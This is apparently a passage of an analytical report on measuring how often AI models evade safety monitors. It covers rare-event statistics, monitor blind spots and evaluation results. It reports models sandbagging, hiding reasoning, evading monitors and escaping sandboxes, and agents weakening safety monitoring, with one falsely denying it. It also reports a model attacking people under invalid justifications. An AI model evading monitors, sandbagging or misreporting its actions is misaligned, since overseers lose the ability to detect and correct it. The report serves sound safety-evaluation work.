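A test with hundreds of runs can still provide little evidence about evasion. In its multiple-choice test of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI measured the monitor's recall only on questions that Astra answered correctly under normal conditions but incorrectly when told to underperform. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which suggests that roughly 64 of the 400 questions counted. On the coding version, OpenAI could not report recall for GPT-5.6 Sol because that model did not underperform even when told to.

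OpenAI requires at least three positive cases for side-task and similar tests. This keeps some meaningless points off a chart, but three cases are far too few to establish a pass, because even if the monitor catches all three, the upper bound on the evasion rate is 63%. In the permission test, OpenAI attributed Sol's lower action-only score mostly to two missed cases.

OpenAI's tests with hints need a different rule because a hint may not change the model's answer, which leaves the monitor nothing to detect. The company samples each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and reports a result only if at least 10% of the questions show an effect.

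To find the questions on which a hint had an effect, OpenAI at first kept every question where the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it. But as Guan and colleagues explain, if a hint does nothing, chance will produce a positive difference on about half the questions. Requiring a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors removes most of these. Some of the remaining questions were kept partly because chance inflated their differences, so the measured effects are too large on average.

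Their solution, a cross-fit filter, uses separate samples for the two jobs:

1. Split the samples for each question at random, with 60% for selection and 40% for measurement.
2. Keep the question only if the selection samples show an effect larger than 1.96 standard errors.
3. Calculate the monitor's score from the measurement samples alone, as long as they also show a positive effect.

The filter changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's results. In a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had appeared to drop late in a training run. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onward because the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the apparent drop was noise.

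An evasion test with an explicit side task doesn't need this filter, because the grader checks each run for completion. But the same bias appears whenever a tester uses the results to decide which tasks to keep. Suppose a test has 10 side tasks with 20 completed runs each, and the true evasion rate is 5% on all of them. If the tester drops the two tasks with the most misses, perhaps because they now seem unfair to the monitor, the measured rate falls to about 3.3% on average. A tester who wants to remove an unfair task should do so before seeing the monitor's scores, or measure the remaining tasks again with new runs.

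## How can an evasion rate too low to observe be bounded?

If a test has no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the evasion rate of about 3 divided by the number of runs. To claim a lower rate, a developer has to add an assumption, for instance that the worst results in a small test follow a pattern that continues in a large deployment. Statistical methods based on such assumptions can estimate rates too low to measure by counting, but they can't account for a kind of failure that left no trace in the test.

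### How rare misses add up

If a monitor fails to flag each completed side task with probability p, the chance that it misses at least one of N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 completed side tasks is 63%.

| Evasion rate | Chance of a miss in 100 attempts | In 1,000 | In 10,000 | Clean runs needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
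| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | about 3 million |

N is the number of harmful attempts, which are a tiny share of all runs. The imagined service, with ten harmful runs a day, would take almost three years to accumulate 10,000 of them. Even so, at an evasion rate of 0.1%, there would be a 97% chance that the monitor misses at least one in the first year.

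Keeping the chance of a miss below 1% over 10,000 attempts requires an evasion rate of about one in a million. Showing that directly takes about three million independent runs with no misses. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the tester needs at least 900,000 different tasks.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently in deployment too. Suppose instead there is a 0.1% chance that the monitor has a blind spot the model can use every time, and that it otherwise misses nothing. The average evasion rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of any miss in 1,000 attempts is only 0.1%, and if the blind spot exists, the monitor will miss all 1,000. This is better for a developer worried about a single catastrophic run, and worse for one worried about many small acts of sabotage adding up.

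Using real conversations instead of invented tasks doesn't solve the problem of scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains that OpenAI has the new model write the next response in past conversations, then audits the results. According to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about 10 in some edge cases. The method can't reliably detect behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate five times as high as one in a million.

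A developer can check such forecasts against what users encounter after release, but an evasion forecast is harder to check because nobody sees the cases the monitor misses.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict risk in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It relies on the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if the model answers it safely when tested. The method has four steps:

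1. Take a sample of queries from the same source as the deployment's queries, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries scored at least that high. With 1,000 queries, the share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score.
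4. Extend the line. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, find the score at which the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel type, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this plot. They support this assumption by analogy with other regularities in language models and by how well it works, but don't prove that it must hold.

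They tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries, which is given by the formula above with a different p for each query. The next table gives their average errors as factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

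| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | about 20 | about 330 |

The extmeme-value method is clearly better than the simpler one, but its typical error, a factor of 20 or 50, is large for a release decision. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

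Part of the error comes from relying on only ten queries, which makes each forecast sensitive to which queries were sampled. The tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the tests don't show what happens when users' requests change.

To apply the method to evasion, a tester would replace each query with a side task and each elicitation probability with the chance that the monitor misses that task. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific output directly from the model, without sampling. The chance that a monitor misses a side task in a long agent run can't be calculated this way, so the tester would have to estimate it by repeating each task many times. In a smaller experiment that did use repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 answers per query, the forecasts were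 accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 on average. But the probabilities in that experiment were high enough to show up in a few hundred samples, whereas every estimate is zero in a test with no misses.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar forecast with direct estimates of harm. They rewrote 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, used 30% of the results to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and got close agreement. However, they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same queries appeared on both sides and the forecast was never tested on a new kind of query.

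### Using near-misses

Even when a monitor misses nothing in a test, its suspicion scores show how close it came to a miss. Suppose a model completes 1,000 different side tasks and the monitor, whose alarm level is 0.3, flags every one. The ten lowest suspicion scores are 0.40, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50.

Of the 1,000 runs, one scored 0.40 or less and ten scored 0.50 or less, so the share of runs falls tenfold for each 0.1 drop in score. A straight line fitted to all ten scores, as in the extreme-value method, has almost exactly that slope. Extending it from 0.40 to the alarm level gives a forecast evasion rate of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). The direct upper bound from 1,000 clean runs is 0.3%, so the near-misses appear to have improved the result by a factor of 30. At the forecast rate, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts is 9.5%.

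Even if the pattern is real, the forecast is sensitive to a single run. If the lowest score had been 0.34 instead of 0.40, the fitted line would give 0.04%, four times as high.

A second kind of failure causes a larger error. Suppose one side task in 1,000 leaves so little in the record that the monitor always scores it around 0.05. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of including none of these, in which case the ten lowest scores are the same as those above. The true evasion rate is then 0.11%, 11 times the forecast, and the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts is 67% instead of 9.5%.

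The developer could not have found the problem from the scores, because the hidden tasks are a separate group that doesn't follow the pattern the line describes. A better or more precise fit would not have helped. The direct bound of 0.3% still holds in this example, since it makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. An extrapolation is therefore safer as a reason to fail a model than as a reason to pass one. If the near-misses suggest a rate above the pass mark, the developer has learned something from a test that seemed clean, but the developer should still rely on the direct bound if they suggest a rate far below it.

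In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small model would choose a particular word as its next one, when that probability was too low to measure by ordinary sampling. One of their methods, a simple near-miss method, measured how far the word fell short of the model's top choice on each input, fitted a bell curve to the gaps, and calculated the chance that the gap would close. It did barely better than using the same best constant estimate for every word. A monitor's scores may behave more regularly than these gaps, but a developer would have to show that.

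Near-miss methods also need finely graded scores. If a monitor scores nearly every completed side task 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, the score distribution has no tail to fit.

#### Moving toward the alarm level in stages

Multilevel splitting uses near-misses without assuming that a line continues. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(score below 0.3) = P(below 0.6) × P(below 0.5, given below 0.6) × P(below 0.4, given below 0.5) × P(below 0.3, given below 0.4)

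In the invented test, 100 of the 1,000 runs scored below 0.6. The tester would keep those 100, generate variations of them that also stay below 0.6 until there are 1,000 again, and count how many fall below 0.5. If a tenth of the runs fall below the threshold in each of four rounds, the estimated evasion rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. This takes about 4,000 runs, plus any variations the tester discards, and the last round includes real misses instead of predicted ones.

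Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often a prompt would trigger an extremely long answer or, on the open models, endless repetition. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, built by turning random numbers into text. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. In a monitor test, the variations would therefore have to resemble the side tasks a model might attempt.

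Splitting searches for rare failures by making small changes to near-misses, so it can also miss failures that look nothing like them. In the invented test, the small steps that lower the score from 0.50 to 0.40 might never lead to the tasks that score 0.05.

When methods disagree, it matters whether they tend to err high or low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares a splitting method with one that treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent and tends to overestimate rare events. The splitting method usually did better when both kinds of error were penalized about equally, but the other method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A release decision is closer to the second case, because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The paper also notes that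 some estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events. A developer should not read such a zero as a sign of safety, because it means the search failed.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The tester alters the model so that it misbehaves more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each result by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it:

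estimated rate = average of (miss? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Suppose both models always complete the side task. The altered model evades the monitor in 100 of 500 runs, and each of those 100 runs is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated evasion rate is then 100 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.02%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 5,000 runs, on average, to produce one evasion.

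Wu and Hilton's version altered the inputs instead of the model, while two later studies altered the model itself:

| Study | Models | Rarest events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Three tiny models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion | Beat the other methods tested, with 65,536 model calls per estimate |
| Angell and colleagues | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly around 1 in 10,000 | Matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |

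In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion for GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. They trained an altered copy of the model for each event, mostly to make it produce a particular unlikely word. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method used on average over 800 times less computing power than ordinary sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15.

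Yang and colleagues could check these results because they chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate another way. That choice is also the main reason for caution about applying the method to agents. Their outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long, while an agent's run can be thousands of times longer. The weight for a run is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models multiply and can make the estimates very unstable. The method was also less efficient on events that required several words in any order, and even those events are much simpler than completing a side task without being flagged.

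Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one that, like splitting, searches by making small changes to earlier outputs. The other method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

An unseen kind of failure can also make importance sampling inaccurate. Suppose the original model has a second way of evading the monitor, which it uses once in 1,000 runs, bringing its true evasion rate to 0.12%, but the alteration makes that behavior 100 times rarer. In a test of 500 runs, the altered model has a 99.5% chance of never showing the second behavior, and the estimate stays around 0.02%. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single such run has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 20%. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true rate over many tests, but a developer runs only one test.

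A tester can't easily detect this from the data. The usual check is whether the weights are similar, because a few very large weights indicate an unreliable estimate. But Yang and colleagues explain that the weights can pass this check because the runs that would have had large ones never appeared.

Even a correct estimate may apply to only one wording of a task. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query, rewording raised the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluator who measured a tiny rate on one side task would know little about the rate on a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or conversations with several turns. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often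 lack.

### What testing alone cannot show

Engineers certifying life-critical software reached the same limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that statistical methods can't establish the failure rates such software needs, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, still require excessive testing.

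They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and assuming that the versions fail independently. No feasible experiment can confirm that assumption at such low rates. The same objection applies to a developer that runs two monitors and assumes their misses are independent. Suppose each monitor misses 1 side task in 1,000. If the second misses a tenth of what the first one misses, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than the one in a million that the developer would get by multiplying the two rates. Two language models with similar training could easily overlap that much.

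In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also from 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined what testing, reliability growth models, good engineering practice and other kinds of evidence can each establish. They concluded that combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but not claims strong enough for the most demanding systems.

A clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tester starts with a uniform prior, then after n clean runs the chance that the next k are also clean is (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1). After 1,000 clean runs, the chance of another 1,000 is only about 50%. For a 99% chance that the whole deployment is clean, it can be only about a hundredth the size of the test, so covering 10,000 attempts would take about 990,000 clean runs. That is fewer than the three million above because this calculation averages over the possible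 rates instead of ruling out the high ones, but it is still far too many.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disputes how broadly the limit applies. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. Direct testing can check whether a monitor meets a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, so the older argument is no reason to abandon numeric thresholds at that level.

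#### Prior evidence

A tester with good reason to expect a low evasion rate needs fewer runs to support that expectation. Suppose a developer is 99% confident before the test that the rate is at most one in a million, and has no idea how high it is if that's wrong. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance of at least one miss in the next 10,000 attempts is at most about 1.7%, even under the worst assumption about the remaining 1%. Without that prior confidence, 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, at which a miss in those 10,000 attempts would be practically certain.

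This bound depends mostly on the developer's 99% prior confidence. If the developer were only 90% confident beforehand, the chance of a miss could be as high as 8%. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study how to reason cautiously from an expert's uncertain claim. They expect expert judgment to remain important because people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. For a monitor, the prior confidence might come from results on earlier models or from knowing that a side task has to leave a conspicuous trace, such as a large file transfer. Results on earlier models are weak evidence when monitorability can fall as much from one model to the next as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

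#### Structural arguments

A developer can also design the system so that a monitor's miss alone cannot cause harm. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to assess such a design when the system has two channels. The main channel is complex and will sometimes fail, but the backup is simple enough that it may have no relevant flaws. The system fails only if the main channel fails and the backup is flawed, so an assessor can bound the system's failure rate by multiplying the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the backup has a flaw.

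A comparable arrangement for an AI agent would combine a monitor with a simple barrier, such as a workspace with no network connection. If the monitor misses 1 side task in 1,000 and the developer is 99% confident that the barrier has no hole, any given attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through.

Multiplying is easier to defend here than with two monitors, because whether the barrier has a hole doesn't depend on how difficult a particular run is for the monitor. The argument also holds up over many attempts. If failures were independent, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a 9.5% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 attempts. But if the barrier has no hole, no number of attempts will get through, so the total chance stays below 1%. A monitor with an evasion rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean runs to show, would then meet a target that otherwise requires about three million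 clean runs.

The developer still has to justify 99% confidence in the barrier, accounting for holes that a capable model could find by searching as well as those it might find by accident.

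## Does a measured rate hold for a model that tries harder to hide?

A measured rate often doesn't hold when a model tries harder to hide. In one OpenAI test, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack by GPT-6 Astra when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. It caught fewer when the model knew about the monitor, and fewer still when testers told the model to evade it. A pass mark should therefore apply to the rate measured under the worst conditions that could plausibly arise in real use, with a margin for conditions the testers didn't try.

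A confidence bound on the evasion rate accounts only for chance variation between repeats of the same test, so it doesn't cover a model that starts trying harder to hide. Suppose a monitor catches all 3,000 independent side tasks completed by a model that doesn't know it is monitored. The upper bound on the evasion rate is 0.1%, and catching another 3,000 without a miss would halve it. Neither bound applies once the model learns about the monitor, because the test included no runs in which it knew.

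### GPT-6 Astra's results under different instructions

Astra had not attacked the honeypot in its alignment evaluations, so OpenAI told it to attack and calculated recall over successful attacks only. Recall was 100% when the prompt did not mention monitors, substantially lower when it said that a chain-of-thought-only monitor was watching, and lowest when it told the model to evade that monitor.

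The drop from awareness alone matters most for real use, because nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A deployed model could easily know it is monitored, since OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools.

Mentioning monitoring in the prompt made no such difference in OpenAI's test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities. The monitor, which was built to spot sandbagging and read only the model's chain of thought, did about as well either way. But when testers told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the sandbagged questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same instruction. It caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of internal coding tasks.

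Monitors that read more than the chain of thought did far better on some hidden tasks, but not on sandbagging. The table gives the lowest recall OpenAI reported for each combination of task and monitor.

| Hidden task | Monitor | Recall on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot attack | Full context | 100% |
| Sabotage in OpenAI's codebase | Full context, built for the test | Close to 100% |
| Sandbagging on WMDP | Chain of thought only | Below 11% |
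| Sandbagging on WMDP | First production layer, full context | Close to 0% |
| Sandbagging on coding tasks | Chain of thought only | 0% |
| Sandbagging on coding tasks | First production layer, full context | 2.1% |

Sandbagging is harder to detect than an attack on a honeypot, because a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake, while an attack leaves incriminating actions in the record whatever the model writes about them. On WMDP, the first production layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, even without an instruction to evade. On the coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging without that instruction and 2.1% with it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

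A specialized sandbagging monitor with the full context might do somewhat better. OpenAI did not report results for one, so its figures don't show how much of the problem comes from the monitor and how much from the lack of evidence in the record.

Astra evaded chain-of-thought-only monitors more often at lower reasoning effort in both the sabotage test and the workspace-escape test. In the sabotage test, it also evaded them more often when it had step-by-step instructions for the side task. OpenAI published an example of a sabotage run that got past the full-context monitor.

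#### Tasks that need written reasoning

OpenAI found one substantial limit on Astra's ability to hide. It gave Astra and Sol side tasks during software work, which were difficult math problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither model solved them without the monitor noticing. Sol nearly always failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved those problems, but a full-context monitor detected the extra work every time.

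The monitor had an advantage in this test because it was told to look for irrelevant math. Still, the result suggests that the tasks Astra can hide are mostly those it can do without writing out its reasoning.

That limit is becoming less reassuring as models do more without written reasoning. AISI measures this ability as the time a skilled student would need to solve math competition problems that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if Astra's training data had included some of the problems.

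#### Lower monitorability on request

OpenAI also tested whether a model could manipulate its own monitorability score. Testers gave Astra and Sol impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, and asked them to be either more or less monitorable. The monitor caught about the same share of Sol's cheating either way. It caught a smaller share of Astra's when testers asked for less monitorability, but Astra seemed unable to raise that share when they asked for more.

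Astra's failure to raise recall is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the model can't make itself look easier to monitor than it normally is. But a model could still mislead a developer by behaving normally during the test and hiding more in real use, in which case even an accurate measurement would be too favorable. Repeating the test under normal conditions can't rule this out, but a developer can measure how far recall falls when the model tries to lower it.

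### How the results have changed across models

Since May 2026, AISI has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one test, AISI asks models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor reads their actions but not their reasoning.

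In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its actual attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer.

The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The other 36% or so were actual attempts, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The 16% is not comparable to the 15% for earlier models, which excludes refusals, as the 45% does.

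Neither 45% nor 16% is an evasion rate over completed side tasks. The denominator of the 45% is all attempts, including any that failed to get out of the sandbox. If three quarters of the attempts succeeded, the evasion rate over completed tasks would be 60%. It can't be below 45%, because completed escapes can't outnumber attempts.

A refusal prevents harm when a person tries to misuse a model, but a model pursuing its own goal has no request to refuse. A developer worried about misalignment should therefore not subtract the 64%.

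AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor could not read the model's reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of what a full-context monitor would miss in production. It is better evidence of a trend, although DERWENT's lower rate shows that the rate doesn't rise with every new model. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

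A measured rate can change just as much when the testers improve. In AISI's November study, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how well the tests were prepared. Evasion rates from agents that weren't tuned for concealment, such as those in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, may therefore be too low.

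### Does telling a model to hide overstate the danger?

A model in ordinary use has no instruction to hide, as OpenAI pointed out when it released Astra.

There is good evidence that models rarely hide things unprompted. Astra left the honeypot alone until OpenAI told it to attack. Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, describes Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought as "free of spontaneous obfuscation". OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases and that METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

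But this evidence is about the attempt rate, and a pass mark limits the evasion rate. If a model makes a tenth as many harmful attempts and the monitor misses the same share, a developer can expect a tenth as many unnoticed ones. A developer who allows a higher evasion rate because the model seldom misbehaves, and then cites the low attempt rate as a separate reason for release, would be counting the same good behavior twice.

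Monitoring can also fail when nobody has asked a model to evade it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI gave neither case its highest priority, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company doesn't yet know whether the models misunderstood why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it.

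These two cases are a reason not to assume that a model becomes harder to monitor only when it is told to evade. But two cases are too few to give a rate, and disabling a monitor is different from evading a working one.

A model can also become harder to monitor without trying to hide anything. Yong and colleagues trained models to control their persona, with no training in concealment or evasion, and found that the models revealed less in their chains of thought. Hidden tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to catch.

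A model's faulty reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

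The objection is stronger against tests that give a model help it wouldn't otherwise have. Step-by-step instructions for sabotaging a particular service may make the model look more dangerous than it is, unless it could find or work out the same steps in real use. But testing a model by telling it to hide doesn't set a strict upper limit on what a monitor might miss, because a model that had practiced evasion might do better than one told to try it for the first time.

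### The worst credible condition

A developer should apply the pass mark to each credible condition separately, not to an average. Suppose a test has 300 independent completed side tasks in each of three conditions, and the pass mark is 5%:

| Condition | Misses | Observed evasion rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of monitoring | 1 of 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Told it is monitored | 6 of 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
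| Told to evade the monitor | 21 of 300 | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| All runs pooled | 28 of 900 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

As with a weak group of side tasks, the pooled result passes even though the model fails when it tries to hide.

If a model must pass in every condition, the extra tests need no statistical correction. A model whose true rate is 5% or higher in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But a model whose true rate is below 5% in every condition is more likely to fail than it would be with a single test. In the earlier 153-run test that allowed three misses, a model with a true rate of 1% passed 93% of the time. With three such tests and the same true rate in each, it would pass all of them only about 80% of the time, and the developer would need 459 runs.

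A test condition is credible if it could arise in the planned deployment. This includes the model knowing about the monitor and every reasoning setting available to users. OpenAI also tested Astra with reasoning switched off, which leaves a monitor only the actions to read. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer that setting, so a release test could reasonably leave it out, but OpenAI would have to add it to the test before offering it.

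Testers should treat deliberate evasion of the monitor as a credible risk even if the model has never tried it unprompted. Testers who assume the model won't try to hide can't learn whether the monitor would help if the developer had misjudged the model's alignment.

#### Naming the monitor

A pass mark needs to state the monitor's scope and which part of the review process the mark covers. On the honeypot test, Astra would pass a 5% mark with a full-context monitor if there were enough successful attacks, but it would probably fail with a chain-of-thought-only monitor. On sandbagging, it would fail with every monitor OpenAI reported. Without these details, "Astra's evasion rate" could mean almost any number from 0% to 100%.

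Even a full-context result may cover only the first step of the monitoring process. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag artificial attack records, but not how many of those records reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a record that an earlier monitor flagged.

### A margin for untested conditions

Testers can't try every way a model might hide, so the worst measured condition may not be the worst possible one. A safety margin allows for some of the difference. The simplest kind divides the pass mark by a safety factor. With a 5% mark and a factor of 4, the upper bound in the tests would have to stay below 1.25%.

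| Safety factor | Required upper bound | Clean runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 239 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 23 | 0.22% | 1,377 |

A developer could base the factor on earlier tests. If its own staff measured an evasion rate of 1% on the previous model, and an outside team with more time later reached 4% on the same model and monitor, the first measurement was too low by a factor of 4. Several such comparisons would be better than one, and a cautious developer would use the largest factor. The last row uses AISI's November range but treats "under 1%" as 1%, so covering the full range would require a larger factor.

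A margin like this makes sense for better-prepared attempts by a model the developer has already tested, but a new model still needs its own test. When the models were told to evade the monitor, the evasion rate on WMDP rose from nearly zero for Sol to more than 89% for Astra, and no plausible safety factor based on Sol would have covered that increase. The margin also does not help with a hidden task that the monitor nearly always misses, such as sandbagging on WMDP. In that case, the developer needs another safeguard or a different way to check the model's abilities.

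### How long a result stays valid

Chain-of-thought controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like, and high controllability is one warning sign that a new model will be harder to monitor. OpenAI tests this by pairing ordinary benchmark questions with instructions such as writing the reasoning entirely in lowercase. A model that can't do this may also have trouble keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

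Longer chains of thought are harder to control, and GPT-6 Astra tends to write shorter ones, so a fair comparison has to use chains of similar length. Among chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A developer that had relied on GPT-5.5's low score would have greatly underestimated Astra's ability to control its chain of thought.

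The change continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI published the card 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. Any release decision about the newer model based on September's rates would have used figures that were already too favorable.

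A test result can become outdated while a model is still being trained. Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, so a test on an early version would have underestimated the final model's. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the increase by directly grading the chain of thought to any significant extent. In its November research on the causes, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. It expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

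OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A pass mark would fit this process if each pass applied only to the model version and monitor tested. A pass would lapse after further training or a change to the monitor's model, instructions or alarm level. A new reasoning setting or wider access to tools would require new tests under those conditions.

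An expiry date is sensible even if the system has not changed, because testers may find better ways to prepare their tests. The 75 days between OpenAI's two system cards suggest that a year would be too long. No published evidence establishes the right interval, but a limit of about three months would be easier to defend, with an earlier retest after any of the changes above.

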